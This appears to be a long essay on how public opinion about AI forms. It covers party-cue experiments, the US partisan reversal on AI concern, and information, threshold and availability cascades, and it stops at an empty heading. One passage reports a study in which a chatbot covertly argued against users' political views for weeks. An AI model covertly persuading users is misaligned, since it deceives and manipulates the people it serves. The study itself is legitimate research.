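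People might still ignore information that contradicts their leader. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), using 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. The leader was Trump or Joe Biden, and always took the opposite side from the message. Their question can be written as a sum:

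support = *b* + *a* + *c* + *i*,

where *b* is support without any message or cue, *a* is the effect of the argument alone, *c* is the effect of the leader's opposition alone, and *i* is any extra effect when people meet both. If loyalty made people discount the argument, *i* would cancel some or all of *a*.

For example, an argument might raise support by six points and the leader's opposition might lower it by eight. If people count both, support ends up two points below where it started. If they ignore the argument once they know the leader's position, support ends up eight points below. Tappin and colleagues found no meaningful sign that people discounted the argument. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand wrote that people had treated the leader's position and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence". Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction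 of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the result.

This is consistent with the evidence that people follow leaders. Rand, quoted by MIT Sloan (2023), the business school where he worked, said that the leader's position "certainly did influence partisans' attitudes". In the example, an observer who saw only the two-point fall might conclude that the argument had failed, when the fall would have been eight points without it. The experiment also put less pressure on people to follow their leaders than real politics does, because it presented the leaders' positions without the justifications that friendly media would normally supply.

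Other experiments suggest further limits on how far people follow their own party. *Updating amidst Disagreement* found that people who know their own party's position also take the other party's position into account. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking?* cites Mullinix (2015) on issue importance and party polarisation, and concludes that party cues can have little effect.

The source of a message may matter less when it isn't someone people identify with. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans saw messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some messages were labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost ten points overall. Most participants believed the labels, but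 the labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared passing remarks from a familiar assistant with a full argument from an unfamiliar one. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with a different chatbot that openly argued against their view.

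A single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert persuasion. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure, the open conversation moved 21% of the vote and covert persuasion moved 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so. This rarity only partly explains the weak effect of the covert arguments. Even among people they reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings changed their views no more than the rest. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. The open chatbot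 changed participants' views even though they could easily tell it was trying to persuade them.

This is good evidence that a sustained argument can change minds without a trusted communicator behind it. It is weaker evidence about how long the change lasts, because the researchers measured opinion straight after the conversation. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect shrank from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it. If one conversation can move the vote by 21 points, many of the people who changed their minds probably had no considered view beforehand.

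These experiments suggest that people follow leaders most when they know little about a policy, and that they respond to arguments when they hear them. Outside experiments, they may not hear many. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that in late September 2026, fewer than 6% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A leader or creator can state a position in a few words, and it reaches people who weren't looking for it. Leaders and creators could therefore shape much of public opinion even if a good argument would persuade just as many people who heard it.

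### When it is reasonable to take an opinion from someone else

Everyone relies on others for most of what they know, including their own date of birth. Philosophers call this knowledge from testimony and disagree about what justifies it. David Hume held that we may trust what people say because we have learned from experience that they are usually right. Thomas Reid thought we may trust them unless we have a reason not to, since a child who had to check everything first would never learn anything. On either view, a person can know something without being able to prove it.

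In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that deferring to experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself. A layperson who judges a technical question alone may replace a well-founded belief with a poorly founded one. Experts are in the same position outside their own specialities. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work it reported.

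Political scientists defend shortcuts in a similar way. A single vote almost never decides an election, so few people have much reason to study every policy. Samuel Popkin argued in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) that voters manage by using small pieces of information, such as a party label or an endorsement, in place of larger ones. One of his examples was President Gerald Ford, who bit into a tamale in Texas in 1976 without removing the husk. Mexican-American voters could reasonably take this as a sign that Ford knew little about them.

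The best-known evidence comes from California, where voters in 1988 faced five competing ballot measures on insurance reform. For *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia surveyed people leaving the polls. Voters who could not answer detailed questions about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like those who could answer them. People who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently. Voters did not have to trust the industry to learn from its position, since someone who thought it wanted higher premiums could treat its endorsement as a reason to vote no.

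Lupia's result is a correlation, and voters who knew the industry's position may also have resembled the well-informed voters in other ways. Shortcuts also don't always work so well. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels compared how Americans voted in presidential elections with how he estimated fully informed people of the same backgrounds would have voted. The average voter's chance of supporting a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate.

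The defence of shortcuts also changes how to read the Danish study, because a party's reversal of a long-held position can be good evidence. Suppose a party dislikes benefit cuts, and would back them in 80% of the cases where they were necessary and 10% of the cases where they weren't. If it backs them, a supporter who began with even odds should become 89% confident that the cuts are necessary, since 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) is about 0.89. If the party had always wanted cuts, and would back them in 95% of the cases where they were necessary and 90% of the cases where they weren't, its endorsement should raise the supporter's confidence only to 51%. So some of the Danes who changed sides may have been reasoning well. Cohen's students are harder to defend, because people who had deliberately relied on their party's judgement would presumably have known they were doing so.

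In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins explain when it is sensible to defer to a speaker. A listener can learn from a speaker who knows more and wants the same outcome. If their interests differ, a penalty for lying or a good chance that someone will check can still keep the speaker honest. Deference can fail if the listener misjudges any of these conditions.

One mistake is to trust people on subjects they don't specialize in. The followers in Chmel and colleagues' experiment had reason to think that a food creator knew about food, but this was little evidence that the creator understood health-care costs. Such mistakes can last when nothing corrects them. A mechanic's bad advice soon becomes obvious, but if a creator predicts what AI will do to society in 20 years, followers can't check the prediction for a long time.

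Hidden interests are another danger, because people take interests into account when they know about them. In survey experiments, partisans followed their party less once they learned that lobbyists and donors had influenced its position. But American election rules don't require disclosure of payments to creators, so nobody knows how much campaigns spend on them. The lifestyle creators in the 2024 experiment made their policy videos in a paid fellowship that also checked the facts. Payment doesn't make a message false, but followers who don't know about it can't decide how much to discount what the creator says.

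Listeners can also count the same evidence more than once. If three friends have each looked into a question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, their shared answer still has only a 70% chance of being right. The listener may not be able to tell which has happened.

An opinion taken from a trusted person can go out of date, even if it was reasonable to adopt at first. The man who opposed his hospital's AI tool was right to listen to his friend, who had found that it missed fractures. If the manufacturer fixes the fault, she can test the tool again and change her mind. He doesn't know which fault to ask about, so he will probably keep opposing the tool until she tells him that her view has changed.

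## Why Republicans and Democrats traded places on AI

Most experiments on party cues last a few minutes and concern policies that respondents have barely heard of. American opinion of AI offers a longer test in real politics. Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but this reversed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and backed rapid AI development. Voters seem to have followed Trump or reacted against him. But they might also be responding sensibly to who now oversees AI or to threats to their own jobs, and some may have switched parties without changing their opinion of AI.

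### How the parties crossed over

Pew's question about feelings towards AI in daily life gives the longest record. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the parties up to 2025, counting independents with the party they lean towards, and Roser gives the figures for 2026. The Republican entry for 2021 is approximate because it is based on the gap of about 15 points reported in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025).

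| Pew, % more concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | mid-40s | 59 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 50 | 52 |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by about 15 points among both Republicans and Democrats, and the two groups moved apart only afterwards. Joe Biden was president throughout that period and ChatGPT came out in the middle of it, so both parties' supporters were probably reacting to the same events.

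The national total has stayed flat because the two parties moved in opposite directions. Suppose each party, with its leaners, makes up 45% of adults and the other 10% didn't change. From 2023 to 2025 the total should have moved by 0.45 × (−9) + 0.45 × 5 = −1.8 points, and it fell by two. From 2025 to 2026 it should have moved by 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × 5 = +1.8 points, and it rose by two. Over the three years, a ten-point fall among Republicans cancelled a ten-point rise among Democrats. Unless people changed party, at least 9% of adults must have changed their answer.

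The crossover is hard to explain by chance. The margin of error for a gap between two halves of a sample is twice the margin for the whole sample, or about 3.6 points in Pew's 2026 survey. The seven-point gap in 2026 is well above that, though the one-point gap in 2025 was effectively a tie.

Most of the Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned about AI seem to have ended up with mixed feelings rather than enthusiasm. Only around one in ten people in either party were more excited than concerned in 2026, about the same share as in the whole country in 2023.

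The gap between the parties is much wider on some other questions. In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes concern in both parties about the pace of development. About eight in ten adults also told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans and Democrats seem to disagree more about how serious the risks are than about whether they exist.

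### Following the president

A loyal Trump supporter would probably know that he has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Republicans' worry about AI fell, as we would expect if they took their opinion of it from him. Democrats could have become warier of AI because Trump likes it.

Opinions of individual companies also seem to follow politics. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. The gap for Anthropic was one point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If loyalty to Trump alone shaped these opinions, Republicans should have rated Anthropic lower than Democrats did, and a one-point gap is little evidence of that. But Anthropic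 also lacked the advantage among Republicans that OpenAI had.

In the same poll, The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said that their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. These figures would include someone who went from loathing AI to mildly disliking it, so they don't show how many people like AI. Without the share whose opinion got worse, we also can't tell which way either party moved overall.

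Republicans clearly have not all followed Trump on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of it. If 45% of adults are Republicans or lean that way, more than a quarter of that group must disapprove, even if everyone else does too. Republican leaders also disagree with each other. Senator Josh Hawley has called AI a threat to working people, so a loyal Republican can take cues from leaders on either side.

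It is less clear that Democrats learned their worry from their own leaders. Their concern rose by 15 points while a Democrat was president, and it has kept rising since, more slowly. Voters also haven't come to see opposition to AI as a Democratic cause. Smith (2026) reported for NBC News, in *Poll*, that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, but that voters didn't think either party was handling AI well. By September, Republicans had a small edge on AI in a New York Times/Siena poll, as Rothschild (2026) noted in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.

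### Reacting to who governs AI

A voter could also reverse position without relying on anyone else's opinion, because the danger of a technology depends partly on who controls it. Suppose a Democrat believes that AI will do serious harm unless the government regulates it well, and she puts the chance of good regulation at 60% under Biden and 30% under Trump. Her estimate of the risk rises from 40% to 70% with the change of president, although her view of the technology hasn't changed. A Republican with the opposite view of the two presidents would become less worried by the same reasoning.

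Changes in confidence in the government fit this account. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the shares of respondents with little or no confidence in two institutions, from surveys in 2024 and February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
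| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The relative shift between the parties was 29 points for the government and 13 for companies. If people were responding to the change of president, the shift should be larger for the government, since the companies were largely the same. The national total for companies was 59% both times because the parties' opposite movements again cancelled out.

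Democrats still have some trust in regulation itself. Anderson and Bishop describe a separate survey from March 2025 in which 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union. A Democrat who thinks AI can be regulated, but not by this administration, has reason to worry more than before.

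This explanation works less well for Republicans. Their confidence in the government to regulate AI grew under a president who opposes much of that regulation. Some may believe that light rules are more effective, but it seems more likely that many were expressing trust in the president, which would make their change of mind closer to cue-taking. Trust or distrust in a government can also be second-hand. A Democrat who says that Trump's officials can't oversee AI may have studied their record, or may distrust everything they do.

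### Jobs, age and changes of party

Young people's fears for entry-level jobs probably explain only a small part of the shift. Axios suggests that they contributed because young voters lean left, and in Pew's series, concern among adults under 30 has risen 13 points since 2023. But if these adults make up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, their change would account for 13 × 0.10, or 1.3 points, of the 20-point change in the parties' relative positions.

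A broader version of the argument is that Democrats more often do the kind of office work that AI can do. Bloom and Makridis tested this in *The Politics of AI* (2026), using Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers from 2024 and 2025. Democrats worked in slightly more exposed occupations, meaning that a language model could speed up a larger share of the tasks. By the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. Education and industry accounted for most of the difference; 57% of the Democrats had a degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans.

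The gap in exposure hardly changed between mid-2024 and late 2025, so it can explain a reversal only if the same exposure became more frightening as AI improved. That is possible, but in Bloom and Makridis's data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their own job within five years, a difference well within chance.

Surveys conflict on whether educated people are the most afraid of AI. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which graduates worried most about AI and jobs. But Navigator Research, a polling project, found that graduates and white-collar workers viewed AI more favourably than other people did. Graduates may fear for jobs in general while liking the AI tools they use.

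Comparing questions about jobs with questions about AI's risks in general is more revealing.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own job likely to go within five years (Bloom and Makridis) | 14% | 13% | 1 |
| AI will harm own career opportunities and wages (Axios) | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| Concerned about AI's threat to jobs (da Costa) | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

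The gap widens as the subject gets further from what people can observe in their own lives. One would expect this if the division came mainly from communicators, or from opinions about the government, rather than from experience at work. The comparison is rough because four pollsters asked different people at different times, and da Costa's account is second-hand.

The remaining explanation is that people ktheir opinion of AI and changed their party. In a group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats matching the 2023 figures, 59 Republicans and 46 Democrats would be mainly concerned about AI. If nobody changed their mind, ten concerned Republicans would have to become Democrats and ten unconcerned Democrats would have to become Republicans to produce Pew's 2026 figures. A tenth of each party would have to switch, and the switchers would have to divide perfectly by their view of AI, an issue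 that isn't identified with either party. If instead 70% of the departing Republicans and 40% of the departing Democrats were concerned, a third of each party would have to switch, which is implausible. Converse found party loyalty far steadier than any policy opinion, so changes of party probably account for a point or two at most.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

Politicians were slow to divide over AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state legislatures when neither party had a settled position. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They also examined four cases in which Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws regulating AI between 2019 and 2022. Both parties supported AI policy in those years, including some types of regulation that one might have expected to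 divide them.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan.

1. **How legislators define the problem.** A sentencing algorithm can be a remedy for human inefficiency or a new source of racial bias, and the second description leads straight into an old argument between the parties.
2. **Which policy tool they propose.** A task force to study AI threatens almost nobody. A tax on robots revives the dispute over the size of government.
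3. **Who takes part.** Academics can be credible to both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives may provoke opposition from one of them.
4. **Where the issue lands.** Established policy areas such as education or criminal justice have their own lobbyists, habits and party loyalties, and a new issue can inherit them.

Because AI affects so many policy areas, advocates could choose where to pursue a proposal. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". They cite earlier research in which local policymakers of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters, while state politicians split along party lines on consumer protection. Someone who wanted rules for AI could therefore avoid conflict by starting in a less divisive area. This became harder as lobbyists coordinated and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it strictly.

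The evidence is slightly biased towards showing early harmony between the parties. Only about 2% of the legislators replied to the survey, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. All four case studies are of laws that passed, so they leave out bills that failed because of party conflict. Still, if party leaders had hardly taken positions on AI in 2021, Republicans' greater worry in Pew's first survey that year must have come mostly from something other than party cues. Education is a plausible source, because graduates tend to like AI more and are more often Democrats. The parties later traded places despite this difference in education, which is harder to explain without politics.

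The parties haven't traded places on AI regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republican local officials supported regulation less than Democratic ones did, as Republicans still do. At the time, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters, but Democrats are now more worried.

### Experiments with quotations and candidates

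In late 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried and failed to pass "preemption", a federal bar on states regulating AI. Trump then signed an executive order seeking a national framework that regulates AI lightly. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about such policies. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two experiments from the survey.

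In one, voters read statements by five public figures without learning who had made them.

| Speaker, whose name voters did not see | Gist of the statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must exercise moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
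| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Toscano and Stone conclude that voters are sceptical of racing ahead with AI. The figures only partly support this. More voters agreed than disagreed with Altman's statement (38% to 18%) and Sacks's (35% to 21%), and they split almost evenly on Andreessen's. Far more voters agreed than disagreed with the pope's statement, but he asked developers to be careful and just, which even a keen supporter of AI could accept.

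Because the speakers' names were hidden, the results can't show whether Republicans would follow Hawley or Sacks. They also don't isolate the effect of any one argument, because the statements differ in subject, tone and strength. A test of the speakers' influence would attach different names to the same statement.

In the other experiment, which did use party labels, each respondent considered a candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, and speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make companies liable.

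Republican-aligned voters in the 17 states where Trump did best turned strongly against Republican candidates who supported preemption. They should not have done this if they were simply following Trump, who supported it too, but they may not have known his position, and the experiment never mentioned him. In Democratic-leaning states, Republican-aligned voters favoured Republican candidates who backed preemption. Toscano and Stone divided the country this way after noticing that Republicans in their chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere, so the pattern is more likely to be a fluke than if they had planned the comparison before seeing the data.

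The experiment also measured support for candidates rather than for the policy itself. A Republican might dislike preemption equally whichever party proposes it, but withdraw support only from a Republican candidate because they expected better from their own party. To measure cue-taking, researchers could repeat Barber and Pope's experiment on Trump's positions, using an AI policy.

### Data that would separate the explanations

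Interviews with the same people before and after 2025 would be the most useful data. Researchers could group them by the party they supported in 2023, so that people changing party wouldn't affect the comparison. Pew's party figures for August 2024 would also help date the Republican fall. If most of it had happened by then, five months before Trump took office, his conduct as president couldn't have caused it, although his campaign could have.

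Cue-taking should be strongest among people who approve of Trump and know where he stands on AI. It should also affect beliefs that have little to do with who is president, such as how often chatbots make mistakes. If voters are instead responding to who governs AI, their confidence in regulators should change first, and their worry should change most about harms that regulation could prevent. If job exposure is the cause, worry should rise among people in the same occupations, whichever party they support.

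Gallup's panel of workers comes close to what such a study would need. It records people's party, occupation and use of AI, and about 70% of the workers in Bloom and Makridis's sample answered at least twice. Bloom and Makridis suggest using it to follow independents into and out of the parties. Researchers would have to add questions about confidence in the government and worry about AI, then wait for either to change. The next change of president would be a good time to look. If a Democrat won, Democrats who were reacting to Trump's oversight should worry less once they trusted the new regulators, while those whose worry came from their own work should stay as worried as before.

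## How opinion cascades form

Opinions can also spread through cascades, which don't need a leader whom everyone follows. In a cascade, each person who takes up a position makes others more likely to take it up, so the first few people can determine what thousands end up saying. This can happen because people learn from one another, because it is safer to act with others, or because people who disagree suffer for it. A cascade can change people's minds, or only what they say or do.

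### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people disregard their own evidence and follow earlier people's choices, because those choices seem to be better evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each person has also had a tip, all the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B.

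The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person sees this and reasons that the first person's tip cancels out her own, so she falls back on the slight initial preference for A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have gone to A whatever her tip was. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All 100 people eat at A, although between them they have overwhelming evidence for B.

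In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how often such mistakes should happen. In their simplest model, people choose one after another between two options, one of which is better. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the better option with probability *p*. Each person can also see what earlier people chose, but not why. Anyone who thinks the two options are equally likely to be better tosses a coin.

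Suppose *p* is 70%. The first person follows her own evidence. The second can work out what that evidence was. If his own agrees with it, he makes the same choice, and if not, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The possible results are:

- both choose the right option: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
- both choose the wrong option: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
- they choose differently: the remaining 0.21

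If the first two people agree, the third should copy them even if her own evidence points the other way. Her evidence cancels out the first person's, which leaves only the second person's choice. He had an 85% chance of agreeing with the first person if that person was right and a 65% chance if that person was wrong, so the third person should be 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.65), or about 57%, confident in the popular option. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied whatever her evidence, so he learns nothing from her choice and copies too. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

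A cascade is almost certain to start soon. The chance that none has begun is 4% after four people and 0.04% after ten. In the end, 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%, of sequences settle on the right answer and 25% on the wrong one, however many people join. In general,

chance of settling on the right answer = *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ (2 × (1 − *p* + *p*²)).

The chance of a wrong cascade is 37% if each person's evidence is 60% reliable, and still 6% if it is 90% reliable.

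If each person's evidence is 70% reliable, a crowd of thousands is therefore right slightly less often than the majority of three friends who look into a question independently, which is right 78% of the time. The crowd has far more evidence but uses almost none of it. If 11 people shared their evidence and went with what most of it supported, they would be right 92% of the time.

Copying is reasonable for each person in the model, because someone who joins a cascade is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who relies on their own evidence. But when people copy, their choices don't reveal their own evidence to those who come later. Cascades are also fragile, because a little new public information can outweigh the small amount of evidence behind them.

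The result depends on people seeing choices without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if everyone could see earlier people's evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence would correct a mistake. People who argue about AI usually give reasons, which should make cascades rarer than if people only compared verdicts. But if those reasons are also second-hand, hearing them adds less evidence than it seems to. Petition signatures, "likes" and poll totals are closer to the model because they show only people's verdicts.

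### Thresholds

People may also follow others because an action is safer or more worthwhile when others do it too. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Below the threshold, the person would lose more by acting than they would gain.

Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first rioter. A newspaper would probably report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although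 the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

If *r* is the share of people who have already acted, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*, then

share acting at the next step = *F*(*r*).

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Small differences in the spread of thresholds can therefore matter more than their average. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds form a bell curve with an average of 25. About six of them riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly all of them riot when it is just above that.

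Chance also affects who is in the crowd. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37% of the crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. In another 14%, exactly one person has a threshold of zero and nobody has a threshold of 1%, so that person riots alone. About half the crowds would produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

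Real crowds may be more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between crowds. One plausible reason is that someone who acts slightly earlier than usual can bridge a gap like the one in the second riot.

Thresholds matter most for what people do in public, such as protesting against a data centre or refusing to use AI at work. A town with no protests could have as many opponents of data centres as a town with large protests. A protest can grow without anyone changing their opinion, so its size is weak evidence of how many people have recently turned against AI.

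### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing an opinion that differs from one's private opinion because of social pressure. If a minor event makes the opposition look a little stronger, the least fearful people speak out, which makes it safer for others to do the same. A government that had looked secure can then quickly lose its apparent support.

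*Now out of Never* applies this to the East European revolutions of 1989. East Europeans had hidden their hostility to communist rule, which misled everyone, including themselves, about how likely an uprising was.

Preference falsification is a gap between private and public opinion that can last for decades. It is distinct from a cascade, which begins when one person's public statement changes what others dare to say. In an information cascade, by contrast, people sincerely come to believe what others seem to believe.

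Social pressure could lead people to hide either opposition to AI or support for it. An employee of a company that sells AI may hide her doubts about it, while an illustrator who enjoys using image generators may not admit it to other illustrators. Preference falsification could therefore make opposition look smaller than it is in one group and larger in another.

It is also hard to identify afterwards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that people have recently told him that they never liked diversity programmes but couldn't say so until now. They may have been hiding that opinion for years. But if criticising these programmes has become more acceptable, some may now be exaggerating how long they have disliked them.

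### Availability cascades and Love Canal

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) combined this heuristic with the two kinds of social influence described above. In an availability cascade, the more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems and the safer it feels to repeat, so more people repeat it and others hear it more often.

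A striking event usually starts the cascade. Some people express alarm, and others who know little about the subject take this as evidence of danger. Journalists cover the alarm, which makes examples of the danger easier to remember. Sceptics begin to seem callous, and some keep quiet or pretend to agree. People then hear fewer doubts, so those who had private doubts may eventually lose them.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such spirals "availability entrepreneurs". In 1989, for example, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, campaigned against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. It planned to repeat its message through so many media outlets that consumers couldn't avoid it. The group estimated that one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would get cancer, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in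 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. Demand for apples collapsed before the EPA published its first figure.

Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for $1. A school and over 200 houses later went up in the area. In 1976 the canal overflowed after heavy rain, and the local newspaper began to report on residents' fears.

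Lois Gibbs, a resident, read these reports in 1978 and went door to door organising protests. She urged her neighbours to report any possible symptom, even a few extra pimples. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and President Jimmy Carter soon did the same. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon warned that officials had exaggerated the danger, but anyone who said so risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

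In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents, before other scientists had reviewed it. The *New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Scientists later discredited the study. By the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. In 1987 the EPA found that Americans ranked such sites as the country's worst environmental problem. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody has shown that Love Canal posed a significant risk, and that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

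Their reading is open to several objections. They claim that follow-up studies found no unusual health problems, citing a report by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that has taken money from industry. A later study by Austin and colleagues, *Reproductive Outcomes among Former Love Canal Residents* (2011), found more premature births than expected among children born in the area before their families moved away. This doesn't prove that the chemicals were responsible, but it makes the residents' fears harder to dismiss.

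The residents also had evidence of their own. Tests had found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, and people complained of smells and black sludge. The residents' meetings and conversations probably increased their fear, but Kuran and Sunstein have no similar neighbourhood without such meetings to compare with, so they can't show by how much. Their theory fits the rest of the country better, since most Americans knew about Love Canal only from the news.

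Fear might also have spread without much social influence. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) discusses Love Canal as an example of probability neglect, the tendency to ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is. In one of its experiments, people who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in water would pay about as much to remove a risk as to remove one ten times larger. Millions of people could make this mistake separately after watching the same television report.

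Kuran and Sunstein point out that their theory doesn't depend on any one example. But they chose their cases to illustrate harmful cascades, so we can't tell from them how common such cascades are. They also think that availability cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they give the American civil rights struggle as one example. So showing that a claim about AI spread through a cascade, as the claim about chatbots' water use may have, wouldn't show that the claim was false or that people hold it weakly. Kuran and Sunstein stress that people can be wholly convinced of a danger they know about only from others.

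The four mechanisms overlap, but they have different effects on private opinion.

| Mechanism | Why people follow others | What happens to private opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Others' choices seem to be better evidence than their own | It changes |
| Thresholds | Acting is safer or more useful once enough others act | It need not change |
| Preference falsification | Honesty would cost them approval or safety | It stays hidden, at least at first |
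| Availability cascade | A claim seems truer, and safer to repeat, as they hear it more | It often changes, while doubters go quiet |

### What experiments have found

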